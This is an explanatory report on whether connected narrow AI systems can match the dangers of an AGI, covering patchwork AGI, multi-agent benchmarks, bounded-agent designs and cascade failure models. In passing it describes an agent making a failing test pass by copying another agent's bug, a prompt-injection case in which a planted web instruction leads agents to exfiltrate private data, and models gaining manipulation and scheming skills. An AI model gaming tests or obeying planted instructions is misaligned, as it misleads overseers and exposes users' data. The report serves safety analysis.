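# Networks of narrow AI systems and a single AGI: how the dangers compare and what connection adds

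## Narrow AI, AGI and what it means for systems to be connected

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of its early literature was about one very capable machine. Companies, however, have deployed a large number of more limited systems, which read each other's output, hand each other work and often depend on the same suppliers. That raises two linked questions. Could many limited AI systems, once connected, do as much harm as a single system with general intelligence? And could a superintelligent system with no network connection still do great harm through the people who read its output and act on it?

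Both questions require distinguishing what a system can do from what it is connected to, a distinction that talk of "powerful AI" tends to blur. A chess program that someone puts online still only plays chess, and a very intelligent system remains intelligent if someone disconnects it from the network.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI is competent in only one domain or a few, however strong it is there. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

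A narrow AI system can be better than any human at its task. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, grades systems by performance and breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the framework that lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold among narrow systems that outperform all humans. Superintelligence has the same performance level but is classed as general.

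Definitions of AGI vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition emphasized learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For comparing dangers, these differences matter less than what the definitions share, which is that one system has all the abilities.

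The line between a single AI system and a network depends partly on where the tester draws it. Burnell and colleagues point out that a deployed AI system includes instructions and tools as well as its model (the trained program at its core), and it may be able to call on other AI systems. The researchers would test all of this together, and they accept the awkward result that measured intelligence then depends on the equipment, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

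An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a code runner. Older usage is looser. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Agents can be narrow or broad, and some do only one job.

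### Why the border has blurred

Some AI systems are hard to classify as either narrow or general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a variety of tasks, and specialised AI as systems limited to one function or domain. By that definition, ChatGPT is clearly general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead classes ChatGPT as narrow, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and attributes this view to most experts, though it notes that some disagree. AlphaFold is a standard example of narrow AI, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and propose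 five levels of generality.

A finer scale helps, but it doesn't capture how uneven current models are in skill, despite being general in scope. Researchers call such models "jagged". When Hendrycks and colleagues assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 on ten areas of human cognition, it scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since then.

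The unevenness hasn't gone away. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

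These figures probably overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, correctly answering about 91 percent of the 136 questions they tried, and nobody tested them over sixteen rounds. Models that do research-level mathematics sometimes miscount mugs, and neither "narrow" nor "AGI" describes such models well. Many of the agents that companies now connect run on models like these. The question about many limited systems therefore has to cover them as well as true specialists, and an argument that works for chess programs may not apply to them.

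### Nodes and links

A network consists of nodes and links. The nodes here are AI systems, people and services, and the links are channels through which information, instructions, money or actions pass. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same scheme and the term "network effects". In this report, a network effect is a consequence of how systems are linked that is absent when each runs alone. Economists use the term differently, to mean that a product gains value as more people use it. In a power grid, for example, the line whose failure would bring down the grid may be neither the largest nor the most heavily loaded, so an engineer can't rely on a list of the biggest lines to find it.

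Links differ in what they carry, and four kinds are worth separating.

The loosest kind of connection is shared information. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a food recall using a web page that another company's chatbot wrote. Nobody set up this connection, and quite possibly nobody knows it exists.

A system that receives delegated instructions takes on a goal as well as facts. For example, someone asks an assistant to arrange a weekend away, and the assistant passes the hotel search to a booking agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing a financial analysis. A coordinating agent sends a second agent to find company filings and market news, a third extracts the key figures, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the coordinator writes the analysis. None of the four could have produced it alone. If a group of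 agents reached general ability in this way, the result would be what the paper calls "patchwork AGI". Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make delegation much easier to set up by letting agents find and use each other's skills.

Shared infrastructure connects systems that never exchange a message. A pharmacy's ordering program and a school's timetable assistant may run in the same data centre, and both stop when it does. Strictly, the two programs are linked only to the data centre, but the effect on the pharmacy and the school is the same as if they were linked directly.

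The last kind of connection is access to money or machines, as when a shopping assistant has a stored payment card or a heating controller can fire up the boiler. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The reasoning behind a trade could be identical in both, but a person has to act on the first adviser's recommendation before it reaches the market.

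### Two axes and four cases

How general a system is and how connected it is can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly treat "generality" and "efficacy" (an agent's power to perceive and change its surroundings) as distinct dimensions. The four real systems they profile happen to cover all four combinations of low and high generality and efficacy.

| | Disconnected | Connected |
|---|---|---|
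| Narrow | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A Waymo self-driving car |
| General in scope | ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |

AlphaGo could only play Go. A Waymo car can only drive, but it does so in traffic. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but could only produce text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the right software, could also look at a computer screen, move the cursor and click. The models in the bottom row are old and fall well short of AGI, so they are only stand-ins for the general systems discussed here.

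A system in the "disconnected" column has no network access and no tools, and it affects the world only through output that people read. ChatGPT's users reached it over the internet, so a language model on a laptop with the wireless switched off would be a purer example. Even then, the person using the laptop may become a human intermediary, someone who carries out, knowingly or not, what the system's output leads them to do.

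Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" if an AI system can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries. They rate a system's efficacy from 0 to 5 according to its degree of control and the kind of environment. Comprehensive control in a mediated environment gets a 4, the same as intermediate control in a physical one. Only comprehensive control in a physical environment gets a 5. They offer these ratings as initial heuristics. The ratings aren't based on measurements, so they can't settle what a superintelligence could do, but they illustrate that a system without direct access to the world can still have influence over it.

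### One machine in mind

Much early writing on catastrophic AI risk was about systems in the general row of that table, and usually about a single such system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord as leading examples. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, and later imagined one that turns everything, including human bodies, into paper clips. Catastrophe in this view is one decisive event, which Kasirzadeh contrasts with an accumulative route through many smaller disruptions. Even *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which called for more attention to failures among several systems, accepted arguments by Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a "singleton", one AI with no rival,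 is the more important source of existential risk.

The picture of AI as a lone machine influenced what researchers built and tested. Tomašev and colleagues write that most safety methods assume one powerful system, and give as examples training a model on human feedback and monitoring its written reasoning. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Among the reasons they give are that networks of advanced agents were still rare and that making even one system safe was an unsolved problem, so the old picture is probably only part of the explanation.

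By 2026, safety benchmarks covered interactions between agents but still neglected some of the dangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how safely agents behave. Nine dealt mainly with risks from several agents interacting, the most for any of the ten kinds of risk in the survey. All nine ran in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and gave the agents only a restricted set of tools. None of them tested for cascades, in which a failure passes from agent to agent and grows beyond its starting point.

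### The two claims

The opening questions can now be put as claims:

1. Connected narrow systems can be as dangerous as an AGI.
2. Lack of connection does not make a superintelligence safe.

A narrow system can be dangerous on its own, a point that is easy to mistake for claim 1. Transformer's opinion piece *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new bioweapon using only a model with powerful biological capabilities. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence for claim 1, because the danger comes from one model's capabilities and one person's intentions. Evidence for claim 1 has to show harm that would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, if the same systems had run separately.

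Claim 2 is weaker than the claim that disconnection is useless. Disconnection might make a catastrophe far less likely and still leave an unacceptable risk.

"As dangerous" also needs a definition. Kasirzadeh notes that people usually define risk by likelihood and impact, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest speed, scale and reversibility as refinements to their efficacy ratings. Together, these give four measures: the size of the harm, its speed, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely it is. Speed matters mostly because it determines whether people have time to intervene. Reversibility distinguishes a day-long national blackout from the release of a new pathogen, which nobody can undo.

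Multiplying likelihood by size gives an expected loss, which is useful but can hide important differences between risks. To use invented figures, a 10 percent yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $100 million a year. An insurer with very large reserves might treat them alike, but a government that could absorb the smaller loss and never recover from the larger one would not. Similarly, a network might be more likely than an AGI to cause harm, while a larger share of the AGI's damage might be permanent. In that case, there is no single answer to whether one is as dangerous as the other.

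## Can narrow systems add up to general ability?

Connected narrow systems would come closest to matching the dangers of an AGI if, between them, they could do everything an AGI can. The argument that they could runs as follows:

1. People can split most intellectual tasks into parts.
2. For each part there is a specialist, or someone could build one.
3. Something can send each part to the right specialist and combine the results.
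4. So the group can do most intellectual work, although none of its members can.

Connecting narrow systems can produce a new ability. This is easy to prove, and easy to confuse with the much stronger conclusion that narrow systems can add up to general ability. A scanner and a printer joined by a cable can make photocopies, which neither could do alone, but the combination is about as narrow as its parts. For general ability, the first three steps have to hold for nearly every task, including tasks that nobody had in mind when they built the narrow systems.

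### Bostrom, Drexler and the patchwork

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains far exceeds anything that exists today. Companies and scientific communities are weaker present-day examples. Bostrom expected such collectives to do best on problems that divide into parts which members can work on at the same time and check separately. But the members in his main examples are people, who are already general intelligences, so he leaves open where the generality would come from if the members lacked it.

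*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of AI systems that each perform some task, such as translation or engineering design, and together cover whatever people want done. A fixed collection would always leave gaps, so Drexler includes the development of new services as one of the services. He equates general intelligence with this general capacity to develop capabilities. AI that automates AI research would then improve the whole collection, without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler also denies that the collection would behave like one agent maximizing one goal. He still expects serious risks, including that the services would help bad actors and anyone who wants to build a dangerous AGI agent.

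Not all of Drexler's services are narrow in the sense used here, because he wants to limit the tasks a system works on, not the knowledge it can use. He suggests, for example, that a translation system could draw on very broad knowledge of the world. That system would only translate, but it might still have a good deal of general ability.

Drexler describes a way for developers to build AI, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry about a "patchwork AGI", general ability that nobody set out to build. They expect it because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized systems and then need ways to pass work between them. General ability could accumulate gradually as skills are added, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better system for allocating tasks, and people might not recognize it immediately. It might not even need a central allocator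 if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack. People could also be part of the patchwork, supplying legal standing, a trusted relationship or physical labor, perhaps without knowing what the whole system is doing.

The price argument could fail if general models become so cheap that a business may as well use one for everything. Tomašev and colleagues reply that custom specialists may still be slightly cheaper. That is plausible, but a slight saving is a weak reason to expect a whole economy of specialists.

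### Where the generality sits

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis by a coordinating agent and three helpers. In a stricter version, every part really is narrow. A pension fund wants to know whether a supermarket chain can carry its debts. One program finds the chain's filings, another extracts labelled figures, a calculator works out ratios, and a writing program turns the ratios into standard sentences. A fixed script runs the four in that order.

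The script produces a report that none of the programs could have produced alone, but the system has no general ability. If a hospital manager asked it for a staff rota, it would still try to retrieve the hospital's accounts.

It can also fail at its own job. Suppose the chain sold its shops last year, used the money to repay its banks, and now rents the shops back. Its bank debt looks better than ever, but it has a large new rent bill. Every program does its part correctly, but the report is still misleading. Somebody has to notice that the usual ratio leaves out the rent, go back for the leases, and change the calculation.

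A coordinating agent could divide a financial question among narrow systems and notice when their correct results don't add up to an answer, but only if it knew roughly what a financial analyst knows. If it could cope equally well with a staff rota, a legal dispute and a failed chemistry experiment, it would be close to an AGI with narrow systems as its tools, because dividing up tasks and checking how the results fit together are a large part of general ability. One could test a real system by replacing its coordinator with a fixed script and giving it unfamiliar requests. If performance collapsed, most of the system's generality was in the coordinator.

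A coordinator also has to know a lot about its specialists. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service team whose planning agent could not see the specifications of the database agent's tools. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change a record exactly as written.

A coordinator can also read only a limited amount of text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a team in which the coordinator can read at most W tokens and each report is m tokens long, so it can combine at most W/m reports, rounded down. With invented but realistic values of 200,000 for W and 2,000 for m, the maximum is 100 reports. Each report uses about 2m tokens in total, because one agent writes it and another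 reads it. A network that produces more reports than one coordinator can read needs layers of coordinators that condense what they pass up, and any of them might leave out the sentence about the leases.

In principle, general ability could be spread across a patchwork of narrow systems, so that no single coordinator has it. A brain is generally intelligent even though none of its neurons is. But evolution and learning fitted those neurons to each other, while a patchwork would join products that different companies built for different purposes. Firms and markets are closer precedents, since they coordinate work that no one person fully understands. Their members, however, are people who can tell when an instruction makes no sense.

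Current agents seem worse at this kind of coordination. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An open market of agents would contain many such peers.

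Drexler's service for developing services also leaves the problem in place, because a system that can build a competent specialist for any new task has general ability in the sense that matters here, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Drexler would probably agree, since he argues that a system can have this ability without having goals of its own.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

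Researchers have tested the splitting and combining steps by comparing teams of agents with single agents. Many of these comparisons are unfair because the team makes more model calls. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls, while a single agent may make only one. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer also improves accuracy, without any discussion.

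Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer repeatedly. Choi and colleagues (2025) show how this happens. Over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0 percent, a simple vote on five agents' initial answers averaged 74.7 percent, and the same agents averaged 71.5 percent after debating, so the debate lowered the average score.

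Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything that a single agent can see, M the messages that a team would write on the basis of C, and Y the right answer. The messages come from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. An agent that reads only the messages can't have a lower error rate than the best possible agent that sees everything, because an agent that sees everything could write the same messages to itself and answer from those.

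This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees, but real models lose track of long or messy material. So Tran and Kiela also ran experiments with questions that require chaining several facts together, giving the single agent and the teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the best of five kinds of team averaged 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6 and 42.3 percent. In a separate test with one model, the researchers replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, and a team that worked step by step did better than the single agent.

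The inequality also doesn't apply when no single agent has all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example that amounts to three coin tosses. Each of three agents sees one toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two tosses leaves an agent guessing, but all three settle the question, so the group has knowledge that none of its members has. The agents still have to share the evidence and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for four-choice questions between agents and had them debate, they scored below chance.

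Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and matched the total number of steps. The results depended enormously on the task:

| Comparison | Task | Single agent | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
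| Kim and colleagues | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Tran and Kiela | Chained factual questions, 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| Tran and Kiela | Chained factual questions, 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The last column slightly overstates the teams' performance because it uses the best of several team designs, chosen after the results were known. The worst design scored 17.0 percent on the Minecraft tasks.

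Kim and colleagues found an explanation for the difference between finance and Minecraft in what the agents had done. A single agent researching a merger searched sources one at a time and covered too few of them, in little depth. A team could search regulatory filings and news at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of its budget on messages about the work.

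From their data, Kim and colleagues also derived the rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of the tasks. Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service tasks, in which a simulated customer supplies information bit by bit. They ran about 7,950 conversations and capped the team's output tokens based on the single agent's usage. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons, and the average deficit was 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

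That is a bad result for the team, but its planner couldn't see the tool specifications. Yang and Shi built a fix but never ran it at full scale, so it's unclear how much of the deficit comes from teamwork and how much from a badly informed planner. A different kind of experiment had a similar result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

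Splitting a task seems to help when the material is spread over many sources that agents can search separately, as in financial research. Elsewhere a single agent usually does as well or better for the same money. The agents in these experiments ran on general models, whether they worked in teams or alone, so the experiments are good evidence about splitting and combining work but almost no evidence about whether true specialists could replace those agents. Combining specialists would probably be harder, because a program that extracts labelled figures can't guess what a garbled instruction meant, as a general model often can.

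### What large teams achieved in 2026

Equal budgets are the right standard for testing whether coordination itself adds ability. They matter less for assessing danger, because someone who wants a result badly enough can pay for more agents. Some recent teams of agents have been very large.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system's kernel. Writing it took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

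The best-known result is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026 in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the new achievement was writing out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They produced 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens.

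The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement still to be proved and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could see from the graph which statements were ready to work on.

By November the agents needed less help. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, and they tracked their work in an ordinary shared database. They started with a list of 60 statements outlining the proof and 47 lemmas that the September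 team had proved.

None of this shows that narrow systems can add up to general ability, because all of these agents ran on general models. Anthropic describes the one behind the September proof as a general-purpose research model, and each of its copies could in principle have worked on any part of the proof. If anything, the arrangement was nearly the reverse of a patchwork AGI. Every agent had general ability, and the narrow components, such as Lean's proof checker and the graph of open statements, checked and organized the agents' work.

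The proof does show how much faster a team can be when the work divides well and a machine can check each piece. At 100 tokens per second, an assumed but plausible speed, a single agent would need almost two years to write six billion tokens. This matters for comparing the dangers because a group of agents might do in days what would take one agent years, even if the group can't do anything its members couldn't do alone. However, Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case. Few tasks, and certainly not the supermarket report, have a checker that can determine with certainty whether each part is right.

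### Specialists kept weak on purpose

If groups can be more capable than their members, developers could also use this for safety. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building systems from specialists that are deliberately weak outside their own job. A broad model that improves at everything also improves at manipulation and scheming, and those skills are hard to remove without damaging others. A planner, a coder and a fact-finder without those skills could still do useful work together, while other components monitor them and check their work. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would have less general ability for the same amount of computation, but think the tradeoff is worthwhile.

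They call an agent "bounded" if some limit on its information, design, resources or permissions stops it from perfectly achieving a given set of goals. An agent can be bounded for one set of goals and not for another. A calculator, for example, is practically perfect at the arithmetic it supports but useless for proving a theorem.

A system made of bounded agents is not necessarily bounded. Hyland and colleagues argue that groups acquire abilities that no member has, and this must apply to harmful abilities as well as useful ones. They also warn against an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders, because an attacker could plant instructions on a web page that make the assistant send the data out. The same attack can still work if those three powers are split among three agents. The web agent includes the attacker's instruction in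 a summary, the data agent attaches the file and the mail agent sends it, unless something between the agents blocks the attack.

So limits on the links between agents matter at least as much as limits on the agents. Hyland and colleagues propose some limits on links, such as restricting which inputs an agent accepts and recording where information came from. These are much easier to enforce in a closed system with a fixed list of members than in the open market that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, where an agent that lacks a skill can buy it.

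The coordinator is the other weak point. Hyland and colleagues concede that if coordination requires a fully general agent with access to everything, the system has "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level". They suggest using several independent coordinators that have narrow mandates and check each other, and referring safety-critical decisions to a human or a certified system. In the supermarket case, a narrow coordinator would ideally recognize that the question had gone beyond its mandate and ask an analyst about the leases. That would be safe but slow, and recognizing such cases takes some of the judgment the design is supposed to leave out.

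The proposal is a research agenda, and much of the groundwork has yet to be done. Hyland and colleagues say that the field lacks a formal account of which limits on an agent remove which abilities. Existing methods for shrinking models mostly aim to preserve abilities. Even if developers managed to bound a system, it might not stay bounded, because its owner would have a commercial reason to replace a cautious coordinator with a more capable one. Tomašev and colleagues think such a replacement could suddenly produce a patchwork AGI, without any change to the specialists.

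## How failures spread through a network and strike many systems at once

A network of AI systems can do harm even if it lacks general ability and nobody intends harm. One fault is enough if it affects many systems, which can happen in two ways. In a cascade, the fault passes from one system to the next. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, data or a supplier, without the fault passing between them.

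Cascading failures and failures with a common cause can look the same from the outside, but they respond differently when someone repairs the original fault. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives an invented example in which several AI agents work on the same code. One agent rewrites a function and accidentally makes billing periods leave out their last day. A second agent is writing a function that counts the days in a billing period, and its test fails because of the first agent's mistake. The second agent gets the test to pass by leaving out the last day too. If an engineer later undoes the first change, the second function still returns 30 days for March, which makes this a cascade. If the second agent had left its own code alone, its test would have passed again as soon as the engineer fixed the first function, and the two failures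 would have had a common cause.

The difference between cascades and common-cause failures matters because only harm that depends on connections is evidence that connected narrow systems can be as dangerous as an AGI. Cascades depend on connections by definition, but common-cause failures do so only in a loose sense. Ten products built on the same flawed model are linked only through their shared supplier, and they would fail together even if they never exchanged a message.

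### When one fault becomes many

The standard model of a cascade comes from the study of epidemics. Suppose each faulty system passes the fault to R others on average. One fault then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. While R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first system, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That gives 2 systems when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, the sum is infinite, so the fault can keep spreading until it runs short of new systems to reach.

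How far it gets depends on the network. In the simplest random network, every pair of systems is equally likely to have a link. Let z be the share of systems that the fault eventually reaches. Each of those passes it on R times, so an average system receives it Rz times. Because the links are random, the chance that a particular system never receives it is e^(−Rz). The rest do receive it, so

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

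R is the number of contacts each system has, multiplied by the chance that a fault crosses a link. If that chance is 10 percent, the results are:

| Contacts per system | R | How far one fault spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.7 systems on average |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 systems on average |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 systems on average |
| 11 | 1.1 | 18% of the network, if it takes hold |
| 12 | 1.2 | 31% of the network, if it takes hold |
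| 20 | 2.0 | 80% of the network, if it takes hold |

Even above the threshold, a fault may die out early by luck. In this model, the chance that it takes hold also happens to equal z, so with 12 contacts it dies out early about 69 percent of the time and otherwise reaches nearly a third of the network.

In a network of a million systems, if each system has 11 contacts instead of 9, a failure that would have affected 10 systems on average could affect 176,000. Each system is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would show no difference.

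Language models can produce this kind of jump. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which 1,000 agents chose whether to share a post. When agents had two links on average, the final number of sharers rose smoothly with the number who started. With five links it jumped, and near the jump sharing spread widely in some runs but not in others. The dependence on the number of links is similar, although sharing a post isn't a fault and these cascades started from many agents at once.

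### Why the average number of links misleads

Real networks are much less even than the simplest random one. A fault that travels along links tends to arrive at well-connected systems, for the same reason that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. Russo therefore calculates R as the chance of crossing a link multiplied by κ, the average number of onward links that a fault finds when it arrives somewhere. If k is the number of links a system has, then

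κ = (mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k

Ten systems in a ring have two links each, so κ is 1. If one system instead links to each of the other nine, and those nine have no other links, the average falls to 1.8 links per system but κ rises to 4. Ten systems are too few for a long cascade. In a large random network where every system has two links, a fault could never sustain its spread. If a tenth of the systems had nine links and the rest had one, a fault could sustain its spread if it crossed more than 25 percent of links.

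Russo applied this to 33,105 code changes that AI agents had submitted to 2,731 public repositories, where software projects keep their code. Two changes counted as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. A change picked at random had 2.6 links on average, but a change reached by following a link had about 108 further links. Under this model, a fault in thirteen of the repositories would keep spreading even if it crossed only one link in twenty. Those thirteen contained 42.5 percent of all the changes, nearly all written by a single company's coding agent.

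Russo found opportunities for cascades but did not measure how often faults actually cross a link, which might be far less than one time in twenty. The links also accumulated over seven months. Some changes had hundreds of links, up to 731, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once.

### Networks that depend on each other

A fault can spread through a large connected cluster, but a power grid or communications network needs such a cluster to keep its service running. The mathematics of the two cases is closely related. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, explains that the final size of an epidemic corresponds to a problem in percolation theory, which studies when random links join up into a cluster that spans a network.

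Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, asked what happens when two such networks need each other. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In their model, every node in one network depends on one node in the other, and a node works only if it belongs to its network's main cluster. The failure proceeds in steps:

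1. Some power stations fail, and a few others lose their connection to the main grid and stop working too.
2. The computers that depended on all these stations go down, which breaks up the communications network.
3. More computers are now cut off from the main cluster, so the stations that they controlled stop as well.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

A single random network keeps a large working cluster as long as its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.45 links per node, and they collapse more abruptly. As a single network loses links, its main cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing. According to Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, two interdependent networks still have about half of their nodes working just above the threshold and practically none just below it. Hubs make a single network more robust to random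 failures, but they stop being an advantage in an interdependent pair, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

A later paper with nearly the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), illustrates how the failure of one power station can black out more than half of a system. AI agents that balanced a power grid from data centres on that same grid would create this kind of interdependence, since the agents and the grid would each rely on the other. The original model gives each node exactly one supplier and no backup, which makes it more fragile than most real systems. Batteries and manual controls would make a collapse less likely and probably less sudden.

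### How errors travel between language models

Whether faults spread among AI agents depends largely on how readily one agent accepts another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents typically treat flawed input as valid, whereas a human colleague might question an odd result. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so an otherwise competent agent can make a serious mistake without warning.

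The simplest experiments pass a text along a chain. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which would be easy to miss in a single rewrite. But asking for a funny version encourages dropping details, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

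Translation is a fairer test, because a translator is supposed to keep everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion. Factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the models' output slowed the decline.

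Instructions may greatly affect how well agents preserve a message as they pass it on. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a repeat of an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed on a rumor. The original agents had been told to be accurate. When the repeat left out that instruction, the rumor's meaning decayed significantly faster.

Better models haven't removed the problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks, using documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content after 20 interactions. They made few errors, but those errors were severe. Their successors may do better.

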